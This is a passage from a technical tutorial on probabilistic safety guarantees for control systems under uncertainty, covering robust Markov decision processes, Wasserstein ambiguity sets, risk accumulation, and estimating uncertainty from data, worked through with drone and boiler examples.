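If no single distribution is credible, the engineer can use every distribution that resembles the recorded gusts. A common measure of resemblance is the Wasserstein distance. A distribution is like sand spread along a line, with more sand where values are more likely. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. Making every gust 1 cm stronger in the upward direction gives a distance of 1 cm, as does making 2% of the gusts 50 cm stronger in that direction.

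Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances*, put equal weight on each of N recorded noise values and include every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the result. They choose the distance so that the set contains the true distribution with confidence 1−δ, meaning that the method succeeds for at least that share of possible data sets. For a single noise quantity, and with the average distance just described, their radius is the sum of two terms that both shrink as data accumulate. One of them is

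D √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

where D is the width of a range that is known to contain every possible gust. If the drone's gusts lie between −50 and 50 cm and the confidence is 99%, this term alone is 9.6 cm for 1,000 recorded gusts, about as large as a typical gust. It falls to 1 cm for 100,000 gusts, or 28 hours of flight.

Even with a radius of 1 cm, the set can include a heavy-tailed distribution in which 2% of gusts push the drone up by 50 cm. A drone that is already 0.65 m too high then has a 2% chance of leaving the band in the next second, compared with about 8 in ten million for Gaussian gusts. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also defines a stricter version of the distance, which uses the farthest that any probability mass moves instead of the average. With that version, a radius of 1 cm excludes any gust more than 1 cm beyond the largest one on record. This makes the guarantee much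 stronger, but the engineer has to explain why a larger gust could not have been missed.

### Gusts that are correlated in time

Gracia and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution within its range, but they assume independent noise, as does nearly every method that assigns probabilities to w(k). Real gusts often last for several seconds, so their effects add up like those of a slowly drifting offset.

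Suppose each gust is still Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm, but has correlation r with the previous gust, r² with the one before that, and so on. The variance of the height error is then (1 + 0.8r)/(1 − 0.8r) times its value for independent gusts.

| Correlation r between successive gusts | Standard deviation of height error | Chance of being outside at a given second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 cm | 2 in a billion |
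| 0.2 | 20 cm | 3 in ten million |
| 0.5 | 25 cm | 0.009% |
| 0.8 | 36 cm | 0.5% |

A histogram of single gusts would look the same in all four cases. Chebyshev's inequality does not help either, because the engineer must supply the variance of the height error. At r = 0.8, the correct bound is 12.7%, not 2.8%.

Correlation also breaks the Markov property. If only one of two drones at the same height is in a rising current, their probabilities for the next second differ, so the present height no longer determines them. Calculations that work backwards from the horizon using height alone then give wrong answers.

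The usual repair is to add the wind to the state. If v(k) is the push in the current second, the model becomes

x(k+1) = 0.8 x(k) + θ + v(k)

v(k+1) = r v(k) + e(k)

where e(k) is new and independent each second. For r = 0.5, it needs a standard deviation of 8.7 cm to give v the original 10 cm. The pair (x, v) has the Markov property, and the methods for independent noise apply again. In exchange, the model has one more dimension and one more parameter, r, and the controller usually cannot measure v.

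### How risk accumulates over the horizon

A small chance of failure at each step becomes a large one over a long run. Let pₖ be the chance that the system fails at step k, given that it has been safe until then. The safety probability over T steps is the product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

If every pₖ is 0.001, the system survives 1,000 steps with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance of failure is 63%.

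| Steps | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the chance per step has to be about 1 in 100,000. The drone with θ = 0 and independent Gaussian gusts easily meets this requirement, with a risk of at most 7 in a million over an hour. Over ten years of uninterrupted flight, however, it has about a 45% chance of leaving the band at least once.

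The condition "given that it has been safe until then" is needed because the share of runs that are unsafe at each step does not determine the total risk. Suppose 0.1% of runs are in an unsafe state at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the total risk is still 0.1% if these are always the same runs, for instance because one drone in a thousand has a large offset, but it can reach 100% if different runs are unsafe each time. Adding up the chances for single steps always gives a valid upper bound, but the bound may be very loose.

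Some methods add up an allowance for risk at each step. Casablanca and colleagues certify systems with a lower bound on the safety probability of the form 1 − (η + cT), where η covers the starting states, c is the fixed allowance per step, and T is the number of steps. With η = 0 and c = 0.001, the bound reaches zero at 1,000 steps, although a system with a risk of 0.001 at each step would stay safe in 37% of runs of that length.

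### When eventual failure is certain

Suppose that, from every safe state, the system fails within the next m steps with probability at least q. It then survives m steps with probability at most 1 − q, 2m steps with probability at most (1 − q)², and so on. Tkachev and Abate prove that the safety probability falls to zero at this geometric rate. Under Gaussian gusts, the drone meets this condition with m = 1 and q of about 10⁻²³.

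Bounded gusts can have the same effect. If they range up to 30 cm, eight consecutive gusts of more than 29 cm push the drone out through the top of the band from any height within it. If the gusts are independent, such a run has the same small probability of starting at any time, so it will eventually occur. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) gives an exact criterion for independent noise that can come close to every value in a known bounded set. Some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a region that no permitted noise value can push the system out of. The drone is certain to stay safe if gusts are limited to 19 cm, but with a limit of 21 cm it is certain to fail eventually, though this may take far longer than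 any drone lasts.

Guarantees for unlimited time are therefore fragile. Tkachev and Abate show that an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities can reduce the guaranteed safety probability from 1 to 0. If the drone's gusts, previously at most 19 cm, have a one-in-a-billion chance per second of reaching 2 m, its probability of staying safe forever falls to zero. Its probability of staying safe for an hour falls by less than 4 in a million, so a guarantee with a finite horizon is hardly affected.

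The conclusion does not apply if the chance of failure has no positive minimum. Tkachev and Abate prove that this can happen only if there is an absorbing set, a group of safe states that the system never leaves once it is there. Their proof assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded and that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) likewise finds that, for systems with a controller, the safe set must contain an "attractor" of this kind. One example is the band that gusts of at most 19 cm cannot push the drone out of, and another is the ground. If a flying drone has a 0.1% chance of failing each minute and a 5% chance of landing safely for good, its probability of failing before it lands is about 2%. The target height would also be absorbing if the noise vanished there, but the wind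 blows at that height too.

In continuous time, a system can also avoid leaving the safe set if it is driven back strongly enough near the edge. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) derives the condition while refuting an earlier theorem that guaranteed certain safety under conditions that were too weak. Let h be the distance to the edge, and suppose that the drift away from the edge, divided by the squared diffusion, equals γ/hᵖ. If p is greater than 1, or if p = 1 and γ is at least ½, the system never reaches the edge. If p is less than 1 and the noise does not fade, the system reaches the edge with positive probability, even though the push away from it grows without limit.

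*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that controllers of this type need unbounded inputs at the safety boundary. A drone's motors have a maximum thrust, so they could meet the condition only if the wind died down near the edge of the band.

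## Representing parameters that are not known exactly

Even with a model of the gusts, an engineer who does not know the drone's offset θ has to decide how to represent it.

### Four representations

The simplest choice is a point estimate, a single best-fitting value that the engineer treats as exact.

An uncertainty set Θ is a set of parameter values that the engineer assumes contains the true value, with no claim about which values are more likely. The guarantee uses the worst-case probability, the lowest safety probability over all values in the set. If Θ contains every offset between −0.1 and 0.1 m per second, the highest chance of being outside the safe band at a given second late in the flight is 0.13%, which occurs at either end of the range. A set built from data may not contain the true value. An exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lecture notes by Grand-Clément, shows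 that the worst-case value is a valid bound with at least the probability that the set contains the true value.

The engineer can also represent uncertainty about θ with a probability distribution. In the Bayesian approach, a prior expresses what the engineer believes before seeing data, and Bayes' rule updates it to a posterior as data arrive. For the Gaussian offsets considered earlier, the average risk is 5.8%.

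A set of distributions suits an engineer who knows something about likelihoods but cannot justify any single distribution. For example, the offsets in a fleet might be Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.1 m per second. The average risk then lies between 0.09% and 5.8%.

| What the engineer assumes about θ (m per second) | Risk at a given second |
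|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 in a billion |
| θ between −0.1 and 0.1 | At most 0.13% |
| θ between −0.2 and 0.2 | At most 50% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 5.8% on average |
| Gaussian, standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.1 | Between 0.09% and 5.8% on average |

A probability box, or p-box, is a common way to describe a set of distributions. It consists of two curves that give lower and upper bounds on the probability that a quantity is at most c, for every number c. For example, when θ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the drone's height error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 17 cm and a mean between −50 and 50 cm, depending on θ. The probability that the drone is at or below the correct height is between 0.13% and 99.87%. The curves are separated because θ is not known exactly, and the slope of each curve is due to the wind.

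P-boxes are easy to calculate with, but they discard some information. This one allows a 0.13% chance of being too high together with a 0.13% chance of being too low, for a total of 0.27%, even though no single offset makes both that likely.

### Parametric and interval Markov models

For systems with finitely many states, the uncertainty is in the transition probabilities. In a parametric Markov model, these probabilities are formulas with one or more parameters.

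Suppose a delivery drone alternates between climbing and descending. If it is heavier than its computer assumes, it is more likely to fail in a climb, and if it is lighter, in a descent. Let the failure probability be q in each climb and 0.1 − q in each descent, where q depends on the mass and lies between 0 and 0.1. These numbers are invented and far too high for a real drone. The probability of surviving one climb and one descent is

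(1 − q)(0.9 + q)

The probability of staying safe over one climb and one descent is 90% if q is 0 or 0.1, and 90.25% if q is 0.05. Over ten climbs and ten descents, it is between 34.9% and 35.8%, so the unknown mass hardly affects safety.

Parametric models keep such links between states, but they are harder to analyse. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) names four tools that handle them and describes software support for advanced problems of this kind as still in its infancy. A 2024 survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that users of parametric models typically ask whether some parameter value makes every policy meet the requirement, which is different from the question behind a guarantee. The answer helps a designer who can choose the value, but an engineer who cannot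 needs a policy that works for all values.

An interval MDP replaces each formula with a range. For the delivery drone, it would store only that each failure probability lies between 0 and 0.1.

Interval MDPs are a type of robust MDP, a larger class in which the possible transition probabilities can form any set. Instead of using intervals, a model can limit the total change to a whole distribution. For example, venting a hot boiler might lead to normal, hot and burst with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If the absolute changes may add up to 0.2, the worst case moves 0.1 from normal to burst. The set can also be a short list of complete models, such as one for each type of battery that a supplier may have installed. Suilen and colleagues call this a multi-environment MDP.

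### The robust value recursion

The earlier boiler calculation worked backwards from the horizon with exact probabilities. The robust version also works backwards, but uses the worst permitted probabilities at every step. Researchers describe this as a game against an imagined adversary, often called "nature", who picks the probabilities after the operator picks an action.

Let Vₙ(s) be the highest safety probability that the operator can guarantee for n more steps from state s. With no steps left, V₀(s) is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one. Unsafe states keep the value 0, and for every safe state

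Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of [ min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ P(s′) Vₙ(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s,a) is the set of possible distributions over the next state s′ after action a in state s. The sum is the probability of staying safe if the next state follows the distribution P.

Suppose the boiler's operator knows only these ranges:

| Current state and action | Next: normal | Next: hot | Next: burst |
|---|---|---|---|
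| Normal, wait | 0.85–0.95 | 0.05–0.15 | 0 |
| Hot, vent | 0.3–0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.05–0.15 |
| Hot, quench | 0.86–0.90 | 0 | 0.10–0.14 |

With one minute left, a hot boiler survives with probability at least 0.85 if the operator vents it and at least 0.86 if the operator quenches it. Quenching is therefore better, although venting was better with the exact probabilities. This gives V₁(hot) = 0.86, while V₁(normal) = 1 and V₁(burst) = 0.

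With two minutes left, the adversary has to find the worst distribution for venting. Suilen and colleagues describe a simple method that solves this problem exactly:

1. Sort the next states from the lowest value to the highest: burst (0), hot (0.86), normal (1).
2. Give each state its lowest probability: 0.05, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 0.75, so 0.25 remains.
3. Raise the probability of burst to its maximum of 0.15, which uses 0.10.
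4. Give the remaining 0.15 to hot, which raises it to 0.55. Normal stays at 0.3.

The adversary would like to raise hot to 0.6, but normal would then have only 0.25, which is below its minimum. Venting thus guarantees

0.15 × 0 + 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.773

Quenching guarantees 0.86 × 1 = 0.86, so V₂(hot) = 0.86. Two more such steps show that a boiler that starts normal survives three minutes with a probability of at least 0.961. With the exact probabilities, the result was 0.979. If we instead always pick the most favourable probabilities, the recursion gives 0.994.

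Badings, Simão and colleagues note that many solution methods assume that all models in the set agree on which transitions are possible. Under this assumption, the operator may be unsure how likely a hot boiler is to burst, but not whether a normal boiler can burst at all. Uncertainty about whether a failure is possible is common when nobody has yet observed it.

### Rectangularity

The recursion lets the adversary choose a distribution at each state-action pair independently of its choices at other pairs. An uncertainty set that permits this is called rectangular, or more precisely (s,a)-rectangular, because in a rectangle any permitted horizontal coordinate can be paired with any permitted vertical one.

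The delivery drone's two failure probabilities, q and 0.1 − q, always sum to 0.1, so its true uncertainty set is a line segment and is not rectangular. The interval MDP replaces this segment with a square. The adversary can then set both probabilities to 0.1, which would require a drone that is both heavier and lighter than the mass its computer uses. Over ten climbs and ten descents, the interval MDP guarantees a safety probability of only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, although the true figure is at least 34.9% for every possible mass. The square also includes the point where both failure probabilities are zero, so the interval MDP does not rule out a drone that never fails.

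In exchange, the square makes the calculation very easy. The worst-case failure probability for a climb is always 0.1, so Vₙ₊₁(climb) = 0.9 Vₙ(descent), and likewise for a descent. With the segment, a choice that makes climbs more dangerous makes descents safer, so the adversary has to consider the whole flight at once.

That is manageable with one parameter and two working states, but larger models can have too many combinations. If each of 50 states has two candidate distributions, there are more than a quadrillion combinations. Under rectangularity, the recursion compares the two candidates in each state separately, without listing the combinations.

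No efficient method is known for general sets, even for computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy. Grand-Clément's notes prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general algorithm. The proof uses a traveller on a network of one-way roads. The adversary sets the probability of each road and wants to delay the traveller's return to the starting town. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to one, and so must those of the roads into it. The adversary can achieve the longest conceivable delay only if some round trip visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is a well-known NP-hard problem. The condition on incoming roads makes the set non-rectangular because it links choices in different towns.

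An s-rectangular set is an intermediate case, in which probabilities may be linked across actions in the same state but not across states. Suilen and colleagues summarize results by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) for convex sets, which contain every mixture of their members. The results concern rewards that count for less the later they arrive.

| Uncertainty set | What the best policy may need | Time to evaluate a policy |
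|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | The current state | Polynomial |
| s-rectangular | The current state and random choices | Polynomial |
| Non-rectangular | The full history and random choices | NP-hard |

Choosing actions at random helps if the same value of an unknown parameter makes one action good and another bad. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, the adversary can reduce the expected reward to 55 if it sees the policy's action before choosing the parameter's value, but only to 75 if it has to choose first.

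*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that, in general, dynamic programming can handle only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty sets. Engineers therefore often have to accept a looser description of the uncertainty to get a problem they can solve. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which sets with more links between parameters give less conservative results but make the problem harder to solve.

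With only a few shared parameters, an engineer can recover much of the loss by dividing their ranges into pieces. For the delivery drone, the engineer splits the range of q into ten pieces, each 0.01 wide, solves a separate interval MDP for each, and keeps the lowest result. This result is valid because the true q lies in one of the pieces. The guaranteed safety probability rises from 12% to 31.5%, close to the true minimum of 34.9%. However, the number of interval MDPs grows quickly with the number of parameters, and six parameters with ten pieces each would require solving a million of them.

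### Fixed for the whole run or chosen anew at each step

The engineer also has to decide whether the adversary picks θ once, before the run, or may change it at every step. Suilen and colleagues credit Iyengar (2005) with this distinction between "static" and "dynamic" uncertainty, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with introducing the same idea independently. A guarantee against an adversary who can change θ also covers a fixed θ, because the adversary can repeat its choice, but a guarantee for a fixed θ may not hold when θ can change.

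Letting the adversary change a parameter such as mass can create impossible behaviour. Badings and colleagues' drone has a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Suppose a force of 1 newton pushes it upward for one second and then downward for one second. If the mass is fixed, the two pushes cancel, whatever the mass is. An adversary who can change the mass sets it to 0.75 kg for the first push and 1.25 kg for the second, so the drone keeps an upward speed of 0.53 m per second. On the delivery drone, an adversary who can change q sets it to 0.1 before each climb and to 0 before each descent. The guarantee then falls to 12%, even if the engineer has kept the exact formulas.

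For the drone that holds its altitude, it makes almost no difference whether θ is fixed or can change over time. An offset of 0.1 m per second is bad at nearly every height, so an adversary who could change it would seldom have a reason to. With θ between −0.1 and 0.1, the highest risk at a given second is about 0.13% in both cases.

Allowing an adversary to change the uncertain parameter θ makes the guarantee more conservative. The mistake described earlier, treating a fixed offset as fresh noise, has the opposite effect and makes the guarantee far too optimistic.

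In some rectangular models, static and dynamic uncertainty give the same answer. Iyengar proved this for rewards when both the policy and the adversary base their choices only on the current state. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves a similar result for the probability of ever reaching a given state in an interval Markov chain, which is an interval MDP without actions.

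Over a finite horizon, the guarantee can depend on whether an unknown parameter is fixed or can change at each step. Suppose a machine has to last three steps and has a 50% chance of developing a fault in each one, but the engineer does not know what proportion of faults are fast or slow. A fast fault has a 50% chance of destroying the machine in the next step and is harmless afterwards. A slow fault always destroys the machine two steps after it appears. If the proportion is fixed, the worst case is that all faults are slow, and the machine survives with probability 0.5. An adversary who can change the proportion chooses slow faults in the first step and fast ones in the second, when a slow fault would not destroy the machine until after the third step. This lowers the survival probability to 0.375.

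The controller can also learn a fixed parameter during the run. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but it is not known in advance which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time, so it is right half the time. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe the result and be right from then on. Similarly, the altitude controller could estimate θ from a minute of height readings and correct the thrust. A proof based on the recursion does not account for this learning, because it lets θ change at every step.

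### Are probabilities enough?

Engineers disagree about whether they should describe ignorance about θ with a set or with a probability distribution. The argument for sets, which draws on Badings, Simão and colleagues, has four premises:

1. Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from limited data, so the numbers contain statistical errors.
2. Small errors can change which policy is best and how well it works. With one minute left, venting the boiler is better than quenching it if venting has a 10% chance of bursting it, but worse if the chance is 13%.
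3. A probability distribution over the unknown parameter could account for these errors, but only if there is evidence about which values are more likely. Often there is none.
4. A safety guarantee has to hold for the actual system, which has a single true value of θ.

If all four are true, the engineer should use an uncertainty set and prove a bound that holds for every member.

A flat distribution, the natural choice when there is no evidence, gives different probabilities depending on how the engineer writes the model. Suppose the engineer knows only that the drone's mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. If every mass in that range is equally likely, the drone has a 50% chance of weighing less than 1 kg. But the drone's acceleration depends on one divided by the mass, and if every value of that quantity is equally likely instead, the chance is 62.5%.

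Badings, Simão and colleagues accept using a probability distribution for an uncertain parameter when the likelihoods of its values are known. The dispute is therefore about cases where the evidence is weak, and about whether a guarantee may average over possible systems.

In *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, Valdettaro and Faisal (2024) argue that policies designed for the worst case are often too conservative, and that Bayesian decision theory recommends the policy with the highest average value under the posterior. They start with a prior over transition probabilities and update it by counting the observed transitions. They apply the method to treatment decisions in intensive care.

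Valdettaro and Faisal's method still depends on the prior when data are scarce. Suppose an operator has vented a hot boiler ten times and it has never burst. A standard prior adds one imaginary observation of each of the three outcomes, which gives an average burst probability of 1/13, or 7.7%. A prior that adds a third of an observation to each gives 3.0%. Valdettaro and Faisal warn that a generic prior can assign too much probability to outcomes that have never occurred. In the intensive-care application, they partly concede the argument for sets by also adding a deliberately pessimistic model, a common precaution when the data do not cover every state and action.

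Sets also depend on judgement, because someone has to choose their bounds. Widening the drone's parameter range from ±0.15 to ±0.2 m per second raises the worst-case risk from 6.7% to 50%. A worst-case result is therefore credible only if there is good evidence for excluding values just outside the set.

In *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Ma, Chen and Xu (2024) seek a compromise between trusting one fixed model and planning for the worst. They update a posterior distribution during the run, but replace the plain average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the average over the worst few percent. In a simulated betting problem, their method gave more robust and less variable results than standard risk-averse and worst-case methods, particularly when past records were few.

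In the altitude-holding drone example, the average risk is 5.8%, but half of all drones have a risk below 0.004%, and only about 6% have a risk between half and twice the average. Someone standing under a particular drone therefore learns very little from the average.

The average is the right figure for an operator who counts failures across a large fleet in which each drone has its own offset. Of 10,000 such drones in the air, about 580 are outside the band at any given second. Using the worst case over ±0.2 would give an estimate of 5,000.

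A Bayesian can also answer the person under the drone without averaging over all drones. Under the same distribution, 78% of drones have a risk of at most 1%, and the worst 5% have an average risk of 76%. Suilen and colleagues describe similar questions for parametric MDPs, such as whether a policy is safe for at least 99% of the probability mass. The answer also depends on whether the controller can measure the parameters before it acts or must use one policy for all parameter values. These figures are more informative than an average over all drones, but they still require a defensible distribution.

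For a quantity such as mass, the engineer can often avoid the dispute by measuring it. If the manufacturer weighs every drone and rejects those with an offset above 0.1 m per second, the uncertainty set no longer rests on an assumption about the fleet. About a third of the drones fail the test. The rest have a worst-case risk of 0.13% and an average risk of about 0.01%, so both sides would accept them for any purpose that tolerates a risk of 0.13%. When a learned parameter cannot be measured, the engineer has to obtain the set or the distribution from data.

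## Estimating the uncertainty from data, for physical and learned models

An engineer who cannot weigh the drone can still estimate its offset θ from a flight log. The same approach applies to the weights of learned models. Both estimates need an error bound, and every such bound depends on assumptions that the engineer can only partly check against the data.

### Least squares and confidence regions

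Rearranging the drone equation gives

x(k+1) − 0.8 x(k) = θ + w(k)

Each second of flight therefore provides one measurement of θ, with an error from the gust that has a standard deviation of 10 cm. The least-squares estimate is the value of θ with the smallest sum of squared differences from these measurements, which here is their average. Its standard error after n seconds is 0.1/√n m per second, so 100 seconds give a standard error of 1 cm per second. The engineer needs four times as much data to halve the standard error.

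With Gaussian gusts, the range of 2.58 standard errors on either side of the average contains the true θ with 99% confidence, so about 990 of 1,000 such flights would give a correct interval. The engineer can use the interval as the uncertainty set Θ and take the worst case over it. Suppose the average is 5 cm per second each time:

| Seconds observed | 99% interval for θ (cm per second) | Highest risk at a given second |
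|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.1 to 13.1 | 2% |
| 100 | 2.4 to 7.6 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.7 to 5.3 | 5 in a million |

If θ were exactly 5 cm per second, the risk would be 3 in a million. The uncertainty about θ that remains after 100 seconds raises the bound about 30-fold. Researchers call a failure bound that holds with a stated confidence a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

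The intervals are too narrow if successive gusts are correlated, because 100 seconds of data then contain fewer than 100 independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.8 from one second to the next, the "99%" interval after 100 seconds contains the true offset only about 62% of the time.

With several unknown parameters, the interval becomes an ellipsoid. Suppose the engineer does not trust the factor 0.8 either and estimates it along with θ. The region then consists of all pairs of values whose distance from the estimate, measured in standard errors and adjusted for the correlation between the two estimates, is at most 3.03. This radius comes from the chi-square distribution and grows with the number of parameters. (For data from a running system, the stated confidence is exact only in the limit of long records, because each height depends on earlier gusts.)

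After the drone has spent 100 seconds near the correct height, the factor has a standard error of 0.06. This hardly matters at the centre of the band, where the factor multiplies an error close to zero. But at 0.9 m, the predicted next height has a standard error of 5.5 cm, compared with 1 cm when only θ is unknown. With the extra parameter, the standard error reflects how little information the log contains about heights the drone seldom visits.

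### Bayesian posteriors

Suppose a Bayesian engineer uses the earlier fleet's Gaussian distribution of offsets, with a standard deviation of 10 cm per second, as the prior. The posterior is then also Gaussian:

mean = n/(n+1) × the average measurement

standard deviation = 0.1/√(n+1)

The prior counts as one extra second of flight in which the offset appeared to be zero, so after 100 seconds it has almost no influence. If the average is 5 cm per second, the posterior mean is 4.95 and the standard deviation is just under 1. The risk at a given second, averaged over this posterior, is 8 in a million.

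A prior that is too narrow does more damage. Suppose the engineer wrongly assumes that offsets have a standard deviation of 1 cm per second, and this drone's offset is 15 cm per second. The prior then carries as much weight as 100 seconds of flight data. After 100 real seconds with an average of 15, the posterior mean is 7.5, and the central 99% of the posterior runs from 5.7 to 9.3. The highest risk in that range is 0.07%, but the drone's actual risk is 6.7%.

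*Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (Liu, Cho and Choi, 2026) uses a posterior of this kind in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the set of states from which some control can keep a system out of danger up to the horizon. The dynamics must be a sum of known functions of state and input, each multiplied by an unknown parameter, as in many mechanical systems. The dynamics have no process noise, and only the velocity measurements are noisy.

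The method works as follows:

1. A Gaussian prior and the recorded velocities give a Gaussian posterior over the parameters.
2. An ellipsoid around the posterior mean contains the true parameters with posterior probability 1−δ.
3. Reachability needs, at every state, the fastest rate at which any control can move the system towards safety. The method replaces the rate for each control with its posterior mean minus β posterior standard deviations, where β is the radius of the ellipsoid, and then picks the best control.
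4. If the true parameters lie in the ellipsoid, this pessimistic rate is never above the true one, at any state. The computed safe set then lies inside the true safe set.

The bound holds at all states at once with probability 1−δ, because it depends only on whether the ellipsoid contains the parameters. This probability is taken under the posterior, so it is valid only if the prior is right. An earlier method by some of the same researchers did not require known functions, but it needed a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to another, and its bound loosened with distance from the data. In the new method, measurements at any state improve the parameter estimates used at every state, provided the functions are correct.

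Liu and colleagues first tried the method on a system with two state variables and six unknown parameters. One trajectory of 20 samples was enough to compute a useful safe set, which lay inside the true safe set in every case they show. When they ignored the posterior's spread and treated its mean as exact, the computed set included unsafe states. This comparison illustrates why the margin is useful, but it does not test the 90% probability they aimed for, because they chose true parameters inside the ellipsoid.

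Their second example is a simulated lunar lander with six state variables, and they used five trajectories of 20 samples. They picked 1,000 starting states from the computed safe set, and 981 of the simulated landers stayed within the limits for four seconds. When they used the true dynamics instead of the estimated ones, only 946 of 1,000 did. The failures therefore come mainly from the neural network that solves the reachability equation, and Liu and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover its output.

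The lander's parameters were easier to handle than they would be in practice, because the prior was centred on the true values and the calculation used a radius of 9.37. That radius suits 72 unknown numbers, but the lander has only three, which are ratios of thrust to mass and inertia. For three unknowns, a radius of 2.5 gives 90% coverage.

### Counting transitions

In a finite model such as the boiler's, the unknown parameters are the transition probabilities, and the engineer can estimate them by counting. If a hot boiler burst in 100 of 1,000 recorded ventings, the estimate is 10%. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of such a fraction:

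P(|estimate − true probability| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Here n is the number of independent trials. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives an interval that contains the true probability with confidence at least 1−δ:

estimate ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 1,000 ventings and 99% confidence, the interval is 10% ± 5.1 percentage points. This is close to the 5% to 15% range assumed in the earlier interval MDP for the boiler. The formula holds for every n and every true probability.

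A guarantee needs all the intervals to be correct at the same time. The boiler has five unknown probabilities: three for venting, one for quenching and one for waiting. The rest follow because probabilities add up to one. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the engineer gives each interval a δ of 0.2% to reach 99% overall. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, this widens each interval by only 14%.

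The robust recursion then computes a guaranteed safety probability from the intervals. For the table, we assume that the recorded fractions happen to equal the true probabilities, and that a normal boiler cannot burst without first getting hot.

| Records of each action | Half-width of each interval | Guaranteed probability of surviving three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.186 | 0.854 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.950 |
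| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.971 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.977 |
| Exact probabilities | 0 | 0.979 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives needlessly wide confidence intervals for rare events, because it allows for the largest variance that a yes-or-no outcome can have. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance, which the engineer must know or bound. For an event with a probability of 0.1% and 10,000 trials, the half-width at 99% confidence is 1.6 percentage points with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.12 with Bernstein's.

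Counting works even less well for rare states. Suppose the analyst divides the drone's heights into cells 10 cm wide. A drone with θ = 0 is between 0.8 and 0.9 m too high for about one second in 15 days, so collecting 1,000 records from that cell would take around 40 years of normal flight. Until then, the interval for the chance of leaving the band from that cell stays nearly as wide as [0, 1]. The engineer can start test flights at that height, or use a model that links the cells through a shared parameter such as θ.

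### Estimating the whole transition density

Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, assume a weaker link between states, namely that the distribution of the next state changes smoothly with the current one. They assume no formula for the dynamics and no particular noise distribution. Their running example, a switch with two stable states, may have Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite.

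The method places a small bell-shaped bump on every recorded pair of current and next states. The sum of the bumps estimates how often each pair occurs, and dividing by the estimated frequency of the current state gives a density for the next state. Integrating this density over a cell gives the probability of moving there. The lowest and highest values within each starting cell then give an interval MDP, as before. (Other researchers learn certificate functions from data instead of a finite model.)

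Wide bumps blur real differences between states, while narrow ones make each estimate depend on only a few records. Zhang and Soudjani prove that with the best width, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where d is the number of state variables.

| State variables | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times as much |
| 2 | 32 times as much |
| 6 | 512 times as much |
| 12 | 32,768 times as much |

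A fuller drone model, with position, tilt and their rates of change, has 12 state variables. Halving the error in an estimate of θ, or of a fraction found by counting, takes four times as much data in any dimension.

Errors in the transition probabilities also accumulate. The resulting error in the safety probability is at most the error per transition times the number of cells times the horizon. With 20 cells and a horizon of 60 seconds, the drone's transition probabilities must be accurate to about 8 in a million to bring this bound down to 1%.

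The theorem is asymptotic. It drops terms that vanish as the data grow, so it shows that the method converges to the right answer but does not certify a result from any particular number of records. It also assumes bounds on the second and third derivatives of the unknown density, and starting states drawn uniformly from the whole region, which a normal flight log does not provide.

The size of the cells depends on how fast the density changes from state to state, a quantity called its Lipschitz constant. Many methods require the engineer to supply it. Zhang and Soudjani estimate it as the steepest slope of their estimated density and prove that this estimate converges at the same rate.

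### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It suits a drone whose offset is an unknown function g(x) of height rather than the constant θ. Before seeing any data, the engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values of g at two heights are correlated. Given the data, Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) at every height.

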